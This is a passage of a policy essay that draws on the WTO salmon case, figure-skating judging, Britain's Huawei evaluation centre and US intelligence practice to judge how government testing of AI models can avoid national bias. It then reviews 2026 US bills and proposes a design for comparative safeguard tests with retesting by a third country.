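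The judges then compared Australia's treatment of salmon with its treatment of other fish. Australia allowed imports of live ornamental fish and frozen herring for bait, often without any controls. The judges held that two situations are comparable if they share even one disease of concern. On the panel's evidence, the bait and ornamental fish were at least as risky as the salmon, and Australia had no good explanation for treating salmon more strictly.

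The last step was to decide whether this unequal treatment was a disguised restriction on trade. The panel had no written admission from an official that the aim was to protect salmon farmers, so it relied on six signs, and the judges accepted five.

| Sign that the ban was protectionist | Appellate Body's view |
|---|---|
| The difference in treatment was arbitrary | Accepted as a warning |
| The difference was large (a ban against free entry) | Accepted as a separate warning |
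| Australia had no proper risk assessment | Accepted as a strong indication |
| Australia discriminated between salmon and the other fish | Rejected because it repeated the first sign |
| Officials reversed the 1995 draft without explaining why | Accepted |
| Australia seemed less strict about salmon moving within the country | Accepted, but given little weight |

The panel had suggested that pressure from the domestic salmon industry might explain the reversal. Australia objected that this was speculation and that governments are free to reject a draft. The judges agreed on the second point, but still counted the unexplained change alongside the other signs. Critics of a testing office could use the same approach, since they rarely have direct evidence of motive either. They would have to avoid counting one fact several times, which is why the judges threw out the fourth sign.

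Australia lifted the ban in July 1999 but also tightened quarantine rules for several other kinds of fish, according to *Australia*, an account by the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT). An equal-treatment rule allows this, because a government can comply by treating everyone more strictly. Canada challenged the new rules. In February 2000 the panel approved ten of the eleven new measures but found fault with a requirement that salmon be "consumer-ready" before it left quarantine. It also ruled against a separate ban by the state of Tasmania, which was not based on a risk assessment. The two governments settled that May, more than four and a half years after Canada's first formal complaint.

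The ruling led Australia to change its policy without replacing the officials who had assessed the risk. However, Australia and Canada were friendly countries and their dispute was about fish, so a similar ruling might not have the same effect between rivals in AI.

### When a government refuses to comply

The WTO cannot make a government change its rules. It can only authorize the winning side in a dispute to retaliate, usually with tariffs, and retaliation may not be enough. According to teaching material from the Jean Monnet Program (2006), the United States won a case against the European Community's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, but the Community kept the ban despite retaliation.

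Since December 2019, a country that loses a WTO case has also been able to escape the ruling by appealing. The United States has blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, so the appeal goes to a body that cannot hear it. In January 2026, a WTO panel ruled against American tax credits that favored domestic goods, and the United States appealed "into a legal void" (Naidu, *Into the Void*, 2026). On November 24, a group of 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the judges had broken WTO agreements by inventing rights and obligations, and claimed to have identified 56 examples. Some members have set up a substitute appeal system, but it binds only those that join.

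The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, also lets a country break the rules to protect its essential security interests. In a dispute with Ukraine, Russia argued, with US support, that each country can judge for itself whether this exception applies, but a panel rejected the argument, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Latest WTO panel report gives U.S. little window for win*. In December 2022 the United States lost four cases in which it had used the exception to defend tariffs on steel and aluminum, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*. The US trade representative's office replied the same day that the WTO has no authority to review national security decisions and that the tariffs would stay (USTR 2022). The United States then appealed, which put the cases on hold indefinitely, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal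 WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*.

Other governments also put security first. The European Union wants the WTO's appeal system restored, but it has suspended its WTO obligations toward Russia to protect its essential security interests. In July 2026 it opposed a Russian request for a dispute panel, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026).

Equal-treatment rules are therefore weakest in security disputes between rivals, where national bias is most likely. They can still be useful there, because a government that has to explain why it banned one product and allowed a riskier one gives its critics reasons they can check, even if it ignores the verdict.

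### Anonymous skating judges

Disclosure rules let others see who decided what, without telling an assessor what to decide. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French figure skating judge said her national federation had pressured her to vote for a Russian pair, apparently in return for Russian help for a French couple in the ice dance. The International Skating Union (ISU) responded with less disclosure, hiding which judge had given which score.

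The case for keeping judges' votes anonymous resembles the case for the secret ballot. National federations nominate judges and can drop those who disappoint them, but a federation that can't see how its judge voted can't punish the judge for being fair. Anonymity should also make vote trading harder, because neither side can check that the other kept the bargain. Publicity can make experts in other fields timid too. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less disagreement in meetings after they learned that the public would eventually read the transcripts.

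But anonymity also stops journalists, rival teams and researchers from identifying a biased judge. In the 2014 journal version of *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz measured which effect was stronger. He could no longer compare one judge's scores with another's, so he compared skaters' results with and without a compatriot on the panel. The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel was large before the reform and slightly larger afterward.

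Anonymity may not have caused the increase, since the ISU also introduced a new points system and began leaving out some judges' scores at random. But those changes should have made it harder for one judge to help a skater, which makes the increase more surprising. Hiding the judges' names at least did not produce the fall in bias that supporters expected. The figures cannot show whether individual judges felt less pressure.

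Many national federations wanted judges' names disclosed again. A proposal from the United States, Greece and Russia to end anonymity won a majority of votes but failed, according to Around the Rings' *ISU Upholds Election Changes* (2021). The ISU finally abolished anonymity in 2016, at the congress that elected Jan Dijkema president, as IFS Magazine's *Jan Dijkema* reports.

Publishing the judges' names has not ended their bias toward their own countries either. In the free dance at the 2026 Olympics, 14 of the 15 couples got a higher score from their own country's judge than the average of the other eight judges' scores, according to an analysis carried by KFGO. The Comeback points out that outsiders can do such analysis only because the ISU has resumed publishing the scores.

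Disclosure seems to help more when someone acts on it. In 2018 the ISU suspended two Chinese judges for favoring Chinese skaters at that year's Olympics. It has since built a system that rates judges on accuracy, consistency and fairness, using three seasons of data on more than 500 judges at 84 competitions. From next season, it will use the ratings when it appoints judges for the world championships, according to Golden Skate. The ISU could have done all this with secret scores, because it always knew who had given them, but outsiders could not have checked whether the ratings were fair.

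### The British center that examined Huawei's code

Britain's experience with the Chinese firm Huawei is closer to AI testing, because Britain had to judge the security of a rival country's technology while its allies and its own legislators demanded a particular answer. British phone companies had used Huawei's equipment since the mid-2000s. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, where engineers could examine the company's source code for flaws and hidden functions.

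Huawei owned the center, paid for it and employed its staff, who needed high-level British security clearance. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government let Huawei keep the center but gave GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, a leading role in choosing its senior staff. It also set up an oversight board in 2014. A senior British cybersecurity official chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from the government and the phone companies. Each year, outside auditors checked whether the center was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and the board published a report.

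The board's first three reports, from 2015 to 2017, concluded that the center had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance, because of problems in the way Huawei built its software. The 2019 report was much more specific, saying that the center had found 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in the software for one type of mobile base station. Some versions were old and had publicly known flaws. With so many copies, an engineer who fixed a flaw in one could easily miss it in another. The center also had trouble confirming that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks, so even a clean inspection would have proved little about the security of those networks.

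In the same report, the board stated that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The board had found bad engineering that any skilled attacker might exploit, but did not claim to have found a backdoor.

Both conclusions were unwelcome to someone with influence. The defects embarrassed Huawei, which paid for the center, and were awkward for British ministers, who in early 2019 were leaning toward letting Huawei supply part of the country's 5G network. The remark about state interference did not help the Trump administration, which was pressing its allies to ban the company. Huawei would have had little reason to concede defects that a hostile tester had invented, but it did not dispute these and had already promised to spend $2 billion on improving its software.

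### Why Britain excluded Huawei anyway

In January 2020 the British government classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor, kept it out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and capped its share of the rest at 35 per cent. The reasons included Huawei's poor engineering and Chinese laws that can oblige companies to help the intelligence services. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered phone companies to remove what they had already installed by the end of 2027.

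The center's findings can't explain the change, because officials had known about the defects in January and had judged them manageable. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk. This reason was technical, but it came from American policy, not from anything the center had found in the code. The government was also under political pressure. In March, 38 Conservative members of Parliament had rebelled over Huawei, cutting the government's majority to 24 in a vote, and relations with China were worsening over Hong Kong.

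The board's next report came out in October, after the ban. By then, a hint of Chinese sabotage would have suited the government. The report criticized Huawei's engineering again and repeated that the NCSC did not think state interference was the cause of the defects. This is the best evidence that political pressure did not change the findings. The board had risked little by denying state interference in earlier years, when ministers wanted to keep their options open.

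This is only one case, and several features could explain it. The findings were specific, Huawei's engineers could check them against their own code, and the board had published its view so often that it would have had to explain a sudden change. Outsiders could not check the judgment on state interference in the same way, because it probably rested partly on secret intelligence.

The arrangement would also have failed the comparison in Article 5.5. Huawei's main European competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, had no similar center or annual report on their flaws, so the public couldn't tell whether Huawei's code was unusually bad. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British network O2. The fault was of a different kind, but it showed that Huawei was not the only supplier with weaknesses. The reports were probably accurate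 about Huawei but gave readers a one-sided picture of the market.

### Recorded dissent in American intelligence

Officials can make a report milder or harsher by playing down a disagreement. American intelligence agencies guard against this in their National Intelligence Estimates, which present their joint judgment. An agency that disagrees can have its view printed under its name in the text or a footnote.

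Dissenters are sometimes right. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, most agencies judged that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding a nuclear weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case. The Energy Department, which employed centrifuge experts, doubted that some aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. Inspectors later concluded that the tubes were for rockets and that Iraq had not restarted the program.

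The rule had worked as intended but did not change the outcome. The public could not read the dissents before the war, and according to the Washington Post no more than a handful of senators read past the estimate's summary. Dissent can also preserve a biased view, as when Air Force intelligence insisted on a higher count of Soviet missiles in 1961. A recorded dissent shows readers that a question is open and who disagrees, so they can consider each agency's evidence and interests.

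### Do analytic standards reduce politicized judgments?

After the intelligence failure over Iraq, Congress passed a law in 2004 that required the new director of national intelligence to protect analysts from political pressure and to appoint someone they could complain to. A 2007 directive requires analysis to be independent of political considerations and sets standards that reviewers can check it against. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain any change from earlier judgments. Under a rule like the last one, Australia's quarantine officials would have had to justify dropping their 1995 draft.

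Supporters of the standards can point to findings that went against the administration's interests. In a December 2007 summary, the intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003, which undercut President Bush's warnings about Iran. But new intelligence was a large part of the reason for that judgment, and critics suspected that analysts were overcorrecting for their mistakes on Iraq, so this one estimate cannot show what the standards contributed.

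In the most relevant case, analysts' own politics and pressure from senior officials both tended to distort findings despite the standards. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, the intelligence agencies' ombudsman for analysis, reported on how the agencies had analyzed foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that analysts who worked on China were slower to call similar activity interference than those who worked on Russia. Some of the China analysts seemed reluctant because they disliked the Trump administration's China policy and didn't want to support it. Zulauf also criticized senior officials for delaying or altering reports on Russia.

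The rules did help to expose the problem, because they gave the ombudsman a standard to measure the work against. The agencies' assessment that March also recorded the disagreement. Most agencies judged that China had considered trying to change the election result but had not tried. The national intelligence officer for cyber dissented, arguing that China had taken some steps to hurt President Trump's chances.

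Written standards do little to protect the people who follow them. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint assessments, judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's activities in the United States. This contradicted President Trump's stated grounds for deporting alleged members without the usual hearings. According to the New York Times, a senior aide had asked for an earlier version to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against the president. The rewritten memo kept the conclusion and noted that the FBI partly disagreed. In May the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the council's acting chair and their deputy. Her office said the aim was to end politicization. Whatever the motive, other analysts could see that officials responsible for an inconvenient finding had been removed.

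Research on the methods is not very encouraging. In a 2018 experiment by David Mandel and colleagues, 50 intelligence analysts worked on the same problem, and half used a well-known technique for weighing competing hypotheses. Those who used it were no more accurate than the rest, and their probability estimates were less consistent. In 2019 Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues found that single reviewers were unreliable when they scored reports against the American standards, but that the average of a few reviewers' scores was much more reliable.

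Neither study measured political bias. To do that, researchers would need to compare similar judgments made under similar pressure, with and without the standards, and no such comparison appears to exist. There is reasonable evidence that recorded dissent and written standards make a politicized judgment easier to spot, but hardly any that they make one less likely.

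## Which designs could work for AI testing

Cricket had many competent umpires from neutral countries, and Gujarat's engineering colleges could repeat a pollution reading within a couple of weeks. By contrast, AI has few qualified testers, and its models change every few months. Some test results have military value, and developers of closed models can refuse to give testers access. No neutral country builds models as strong as the best American and Chinese ones. These differences hardly matter for some designs but are serious obstacles for others.

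### Which conditions carry over

Random assignment needs a large pool of testers with no ties to the companies they test. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. Connecticut's pilot program, which became law in May 2026, will approve at most five testing organizations. If two of the five had to step aside because of ties to a developer, only three would be left to choose from.

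The Gujarat trial also relied on repeat measurements. Repeating a test is easy with an open-weight model, because a downloaded copy never changes, but harder with a closed one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts its model or the software around it. If a second tester gets a different score a month later, nobody can tell whether the first tester erred or the model changed. For repeat tests to be useful, the developer would have to keep the tested version available.

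No neutral country is at the technical frontier, but one could still run some tests, because repeating a test takes less skill than designing one. A small country's institute could send a published set of harmful requests to a finished model and record the replies. It would have more trouble getting a model's best performance on long hacking tasks. Neutral testers are therefore more realistic for safeguards than for capabilities.

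Testers can check a closed model's public safeguards through ordinary paid access, but they can test the model without its filters only if the developer agrees to help or a law makes such access a condition of sale.

To separate safety from promotion, a government only has to reorganize itself. Disclosure and equal-treatment rules also carry over well to AI testing, except where publishing a result would help an attacker.

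### Proposals to limit developers' influence

Most American proposals of 2026 aim to stop companies from controlling their own tests. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In a September letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and for standards set by the government instead of AI companies.

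Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed plan. Licensed outside bodies, which they call independent verification organizations (IVOs), would check AI systems. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose the IVO for each test. A company could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. The IVO would record its plan before testing and justify any later change. It would earn the same whether the model passed or failed, and it could report "insufficient evidence" if the company withheld information. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original tester could block.

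This would remove most of the developer's leverage over the tester, as the Gujarat reform did. Each test would also produce a public statement of the overall result, making failures harder to hide. If the system covered foreign models, the recorded plan and the repeat tests would work equally well against exaggerated findings about them.

The plan does less to limit government influence. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to shield the body that licenses IVOs from political shifts, and note that this body need not be part of government. But they leave political and ideological conflicts of interest to further research, because these are harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

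In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. They want private auditors to do the testing because, they say, partisan influence on federal agencies is growing and recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the agencies' independence. But an administration that gained control of the federal clearinghouse could influence which auditor a company got. Companies could also choose whether to pay the clearinghouse's fees, so a company that expected a bad result might stay out.

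Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of both commercial and political influence, but the safeguards they list mostly concern money and jobs, such as disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before an auditor can join a company. Their four levels of assurance range from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out serious deception by it. The levels don't measure whether a government has influenced the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. A government would approve the nonprofit's standards but not run the audits, so officials would have some influence, but less than the commerce secretary has over CAISI.

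A different proposal concerns the classified hacking tests that President Trump ordered in June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors, with the agencies keeping the final decision. These centers have secure facilities and could catch technical mistakes. They take no money from the developers they would assess, so they have little reason to go easy on them. But the Defense Department would select the centers, and they already work for the agencies whose judgments they would check, so they are poorly placed to resist government pressure.

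### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would both rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs) for testing.

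SAFE would do the most to solve the problem of consent, since developers could no longer choose their tester or refuse access. But it would increase the government's influence over testing, because the evaluators would work for the department that promotes American AI exports, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Pressure on testers could also grow in any system where their results decide whether a product goes on sale. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls CAISI an obvious choice to make that decision. If CAISI had that role, a bad result would delay a national champion's product as well as embarrass the company.

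The original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines independence narrowly. An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and would lose its license if it stopped being independent. The licensing rules contain no similar test of independence from the government, and an official appointed by the commerce secretary would grant and revoke the licenses. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the IVOs remained independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Large developers would also hire their own auditor to check each year whether they had followed their safety plans, which leaves them some room to choose a lenient one.

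Under the same text, an IVO could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The listed grounds for losing a license do not include exaggerated warnings, so an IVO would lose more by missing a danger than by raising a false alarm. This should discourage IVOs from understating risks.

IVOs would assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. That would probably leave out Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. IVOs would then test mainly American models while CAISI went on testing Chinese ones, and readers would have no common scale for comparing the two countries' models.

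The bill also has a safeguard against officials who single out one company. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer that received an emergency order restricting its model could demand a fast hearing at which the commerce secretary would have to justify the order. Courts could then review the order. If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic could have made the government defend a comparable order against Mythos and Fable.

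The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI more roles. The office would both monitor foreign competitors and license the IVOs that audit American developers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The commerce secretary would appoint its director, who would oversee assessments of both American and competitors' systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). One office could apply the same tests to both groups, but combining the roles would reduce bias only if a rule required the office to use the same tests.

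The narrower bill posted by the House Science Committee would also have CAISI support continued American leadership in AI, so the office would keep promoting the industry whose products it tests. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put mandatory testing in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That would move testing out of a department whose main mission is economic growth. But the Energy Department also builds nuclear weapons and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, Transformer notes, so it too has interests in both domestic developers and foreign rivals.

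State laws offer some protection from White House pressure, because state officials don't work for the president. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028, and California has set up a voluntary system for approving independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to Kalkar and colleagues. California may be too lenient, as state bank examiners were when local jobs were at stake, because many of the largest AI companies are based there.

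| Proposal | Softening caused by developers | Softening caused by the government | Hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund for IVOs | Reduces it | Only if the licensing body is independent | Only if IVOs test foreign models too |
| Federal clearinghouse | Reduces it for companies that opt in | No | No |
| Private audits with assurance levels | Reduces it | Partly | No |
| Federally funded research centers | Reduces it | No | No |
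| SAFE AI Act | Reduces it | No | No |
| MONITOR Act | Depends on who chooses the IVO | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Mostly | Slightly, because IVOs risk their licenses | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Partly | No | No |
| Testing in the Energy Department | Reduces it | Partly | No |

The last column is nearly empty because these proposals are mainly about American developers, and their sponsors are responding to fears that those companies have too much freedom. An exaggerated report on a Chinese model would do little harm to the people the sponsors want to protect.

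### The international network

Government institutes already test models together through a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member.

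After the practice run on Meta's Llama 3.1, the exercises covered safeguards in ten languages, and then data leaks, fraud and hacking by AI agents. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the practice run used testing software from Britain (Inspect) and Singapore (Project Moonshot, unrelated to the company Moonshot AI). When members use the same software, their results are easier to compare, but any flaw in it can affect all their results.

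The network could do more to stop testers from understating domestic risks than from overstating rivals' risks. Kenya and Singapore have less at stake than the US government does in the success of American developers, so they have less reason to excuse a weak result. But no member has a strong reason to defend a Chinese developer, and most are American allies or close partners. The network's exercises so far provide little evidence of how members would handle a damaging result.

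Adding China would be hard. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on joint evaluations than on shared protocols or ways of verifying claims. In a joint test, each side might have to reveal how it gets the best performance out of a model, and the other side could use this to improve its own models. A partner with access to the testing systems could also tamper with them.

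Rivals could instead agree on a procedure and run it separately. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. The planes carried only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the host country could inspect the planes before takeoff. The United States and China could likewise agree on one set of questions and one scoring rule without sharing anything secret. But countries can leave such agreements, as the United States left Open Skies in 2020 and Russia did in 2021.

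### A worked design

A single government could adopt a simpler arrangement without waiting for a treaty. Twice a year, its tester would run the same safeguard test on five domestic and five foreign models. A rule fixed in advance would select the newest model from each of the top five developers in each country, as ranked by a named outside index. The tester would send each model the same 400 harmful requests, use the same jailbreaks, and publish all ten results on the same day. After publication, a public lottery would pick two of the models, and an institute in a third country would repeat the test on them within a week. The institute would use ordinary paid accounts under other names so that developers could not give it special treatment.

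The lottery works better if it draws one model from each country rather than any two of the ten. An unrestricted draw has a 44 per cent chance of picking two models from the same country, in which case the repeat tests can't help compare the tester's errors on domestic and foreign models. If a tester understated the risks of all five domestic models, an unrestricted draw would also miss all of them 22 per cent of the time, while drawing one from each country guarantees that one of them is retested.

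Suppose the two tests produce these rates of compliance with harmful requests:

| Model drawn | Tester's figure | Repeat test | Tester's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 20% | 32% | −12 points |
| Foreign | 60% | 54% | +6 points |

The measured national bias (foreign error minus domestic error) is 6 − (−12) = 18 points.

AI models don't always give the same reply, so two honest tests will differ somewhat. With 400 requests, luck alone would typically make each difference in the table three or four points, and the combined figure about five. Luck could explain the error on the foreign model, but it could hardly explain the 18 points. But a test of only two models cannot establish that nationality was the reason, since the tester may have favored one company. Finding the same pattern over several rounds, with different companies drawn, would be much stronger evidence.

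The design works better against some forms of bias than others:

| Form of bias | Effect of the design |
|---|---|
| Testing only a rival's weakest models | Prevents it, unless the selection rule is slanted |
| Withholding domestic failures | Exposes it at once, because readers expect ten results |
| Grading some models more leniently | Exposes it if the lottery picks one of them and the error is large |
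| Choosing a test that suits domestic models | Does not expose it, because the repeat test has the same flaw |
| Slanting the summary | Does not prevent it, but readers can check the ten scores |
| Staying silent about dangerous capabilities | Does not expose it, because the test covers only safeguards |

If a tester falsifies one result in a round, there is an 80 per cent chance that the result will not be retested. If it falsifies one every round, the chance that at least one will be retested rises to 59 per cent after four rounds, or two years.

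The choice of test is the hardest problem to fix. If the tester uses each developer's online service, Chinese open-weight models may look safer than they are, because a criminal can download the weights and strip out the safeguards. Comparing downloaded Chinese weights with filtered American services, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, may make the Chinese models look more dangerous than they are. Publishing results for open-weight models from both the online service and the downloaded weights would let readers choose the comparison that matters to them. The third-country institute could also write half the requests, so that the home government doesn't control the whole test.

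Frequent releases also limit the design. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a model about every two months, so a test every six months would miss about two in three releases. Testing more often would help, and a safeguard test of this size is cheap enough to repeat.

### The case for secrecy

Some people would object that national-security testing should not be neutral or public. A government has a duty to protect its own citizens, and a hostile state might exploit a rival's model in ways a friendly state would not. A security agency can therefore reasonably spend more time on foreign models, and tolerate more false alarms about them, than a consumer tester would.

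Publishing detailed scores can also help a rival by revealing which of its weaknesses its opponents have found. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a measure of a dangerous ability gives a target to anyone who wants to build that ability, and that studying the threat to a country's infrastructure may require deep knowledge of its defenses. The government also has expertise that private testers lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing, and experience in defending against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. On this view, the best reform is a faster route to decision-makers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes that an expanded CAISI send urgent warnings directly to the president.

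Much of this is right, but it justifies partisanship only in choosing what to study, not in reaching conclusions. A president may waste money or provoke a crisis if testers exaggerate the risks of a Chinese model, and may install an American model on military networks if they understate its risks. Secrecy makes such errors harder to catch. The classified overestimates of Soviet missiles, for example, lasted until satellites provided new evidence. Secret testing therefore needs checks that work without making the results public, such as a second team that doesn't see the first team's answer, or recorded dissents.

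The need for secrecy also varies by test. A working attack should stay secret until someone fixes the flaw, and tests of biological weapons knowledge may have to stay secret indefinitely. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses is much less sensitive, as are summary hacking scores like those CAISI has already published. Technology may further reduce the conflict between secrecy and verification. Bucknall and colleagues cite early work on secure testing environments that keep the questions private and on audits that let outsiders verify a reported result.

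Officials also use test results to persuade people who cannot see the evidence, such as when they ask companies to stop using a Chinese model or ask allies to ban it. If they want others to act on a finding, they should publish enough for a third party to check it, or let a cleared expert from an allied government examine the evidence. If they can do neither, they may still have good reason to act on the finding themselves, but everyone else should give it less weight because it is an unchecked claim from an interested party.
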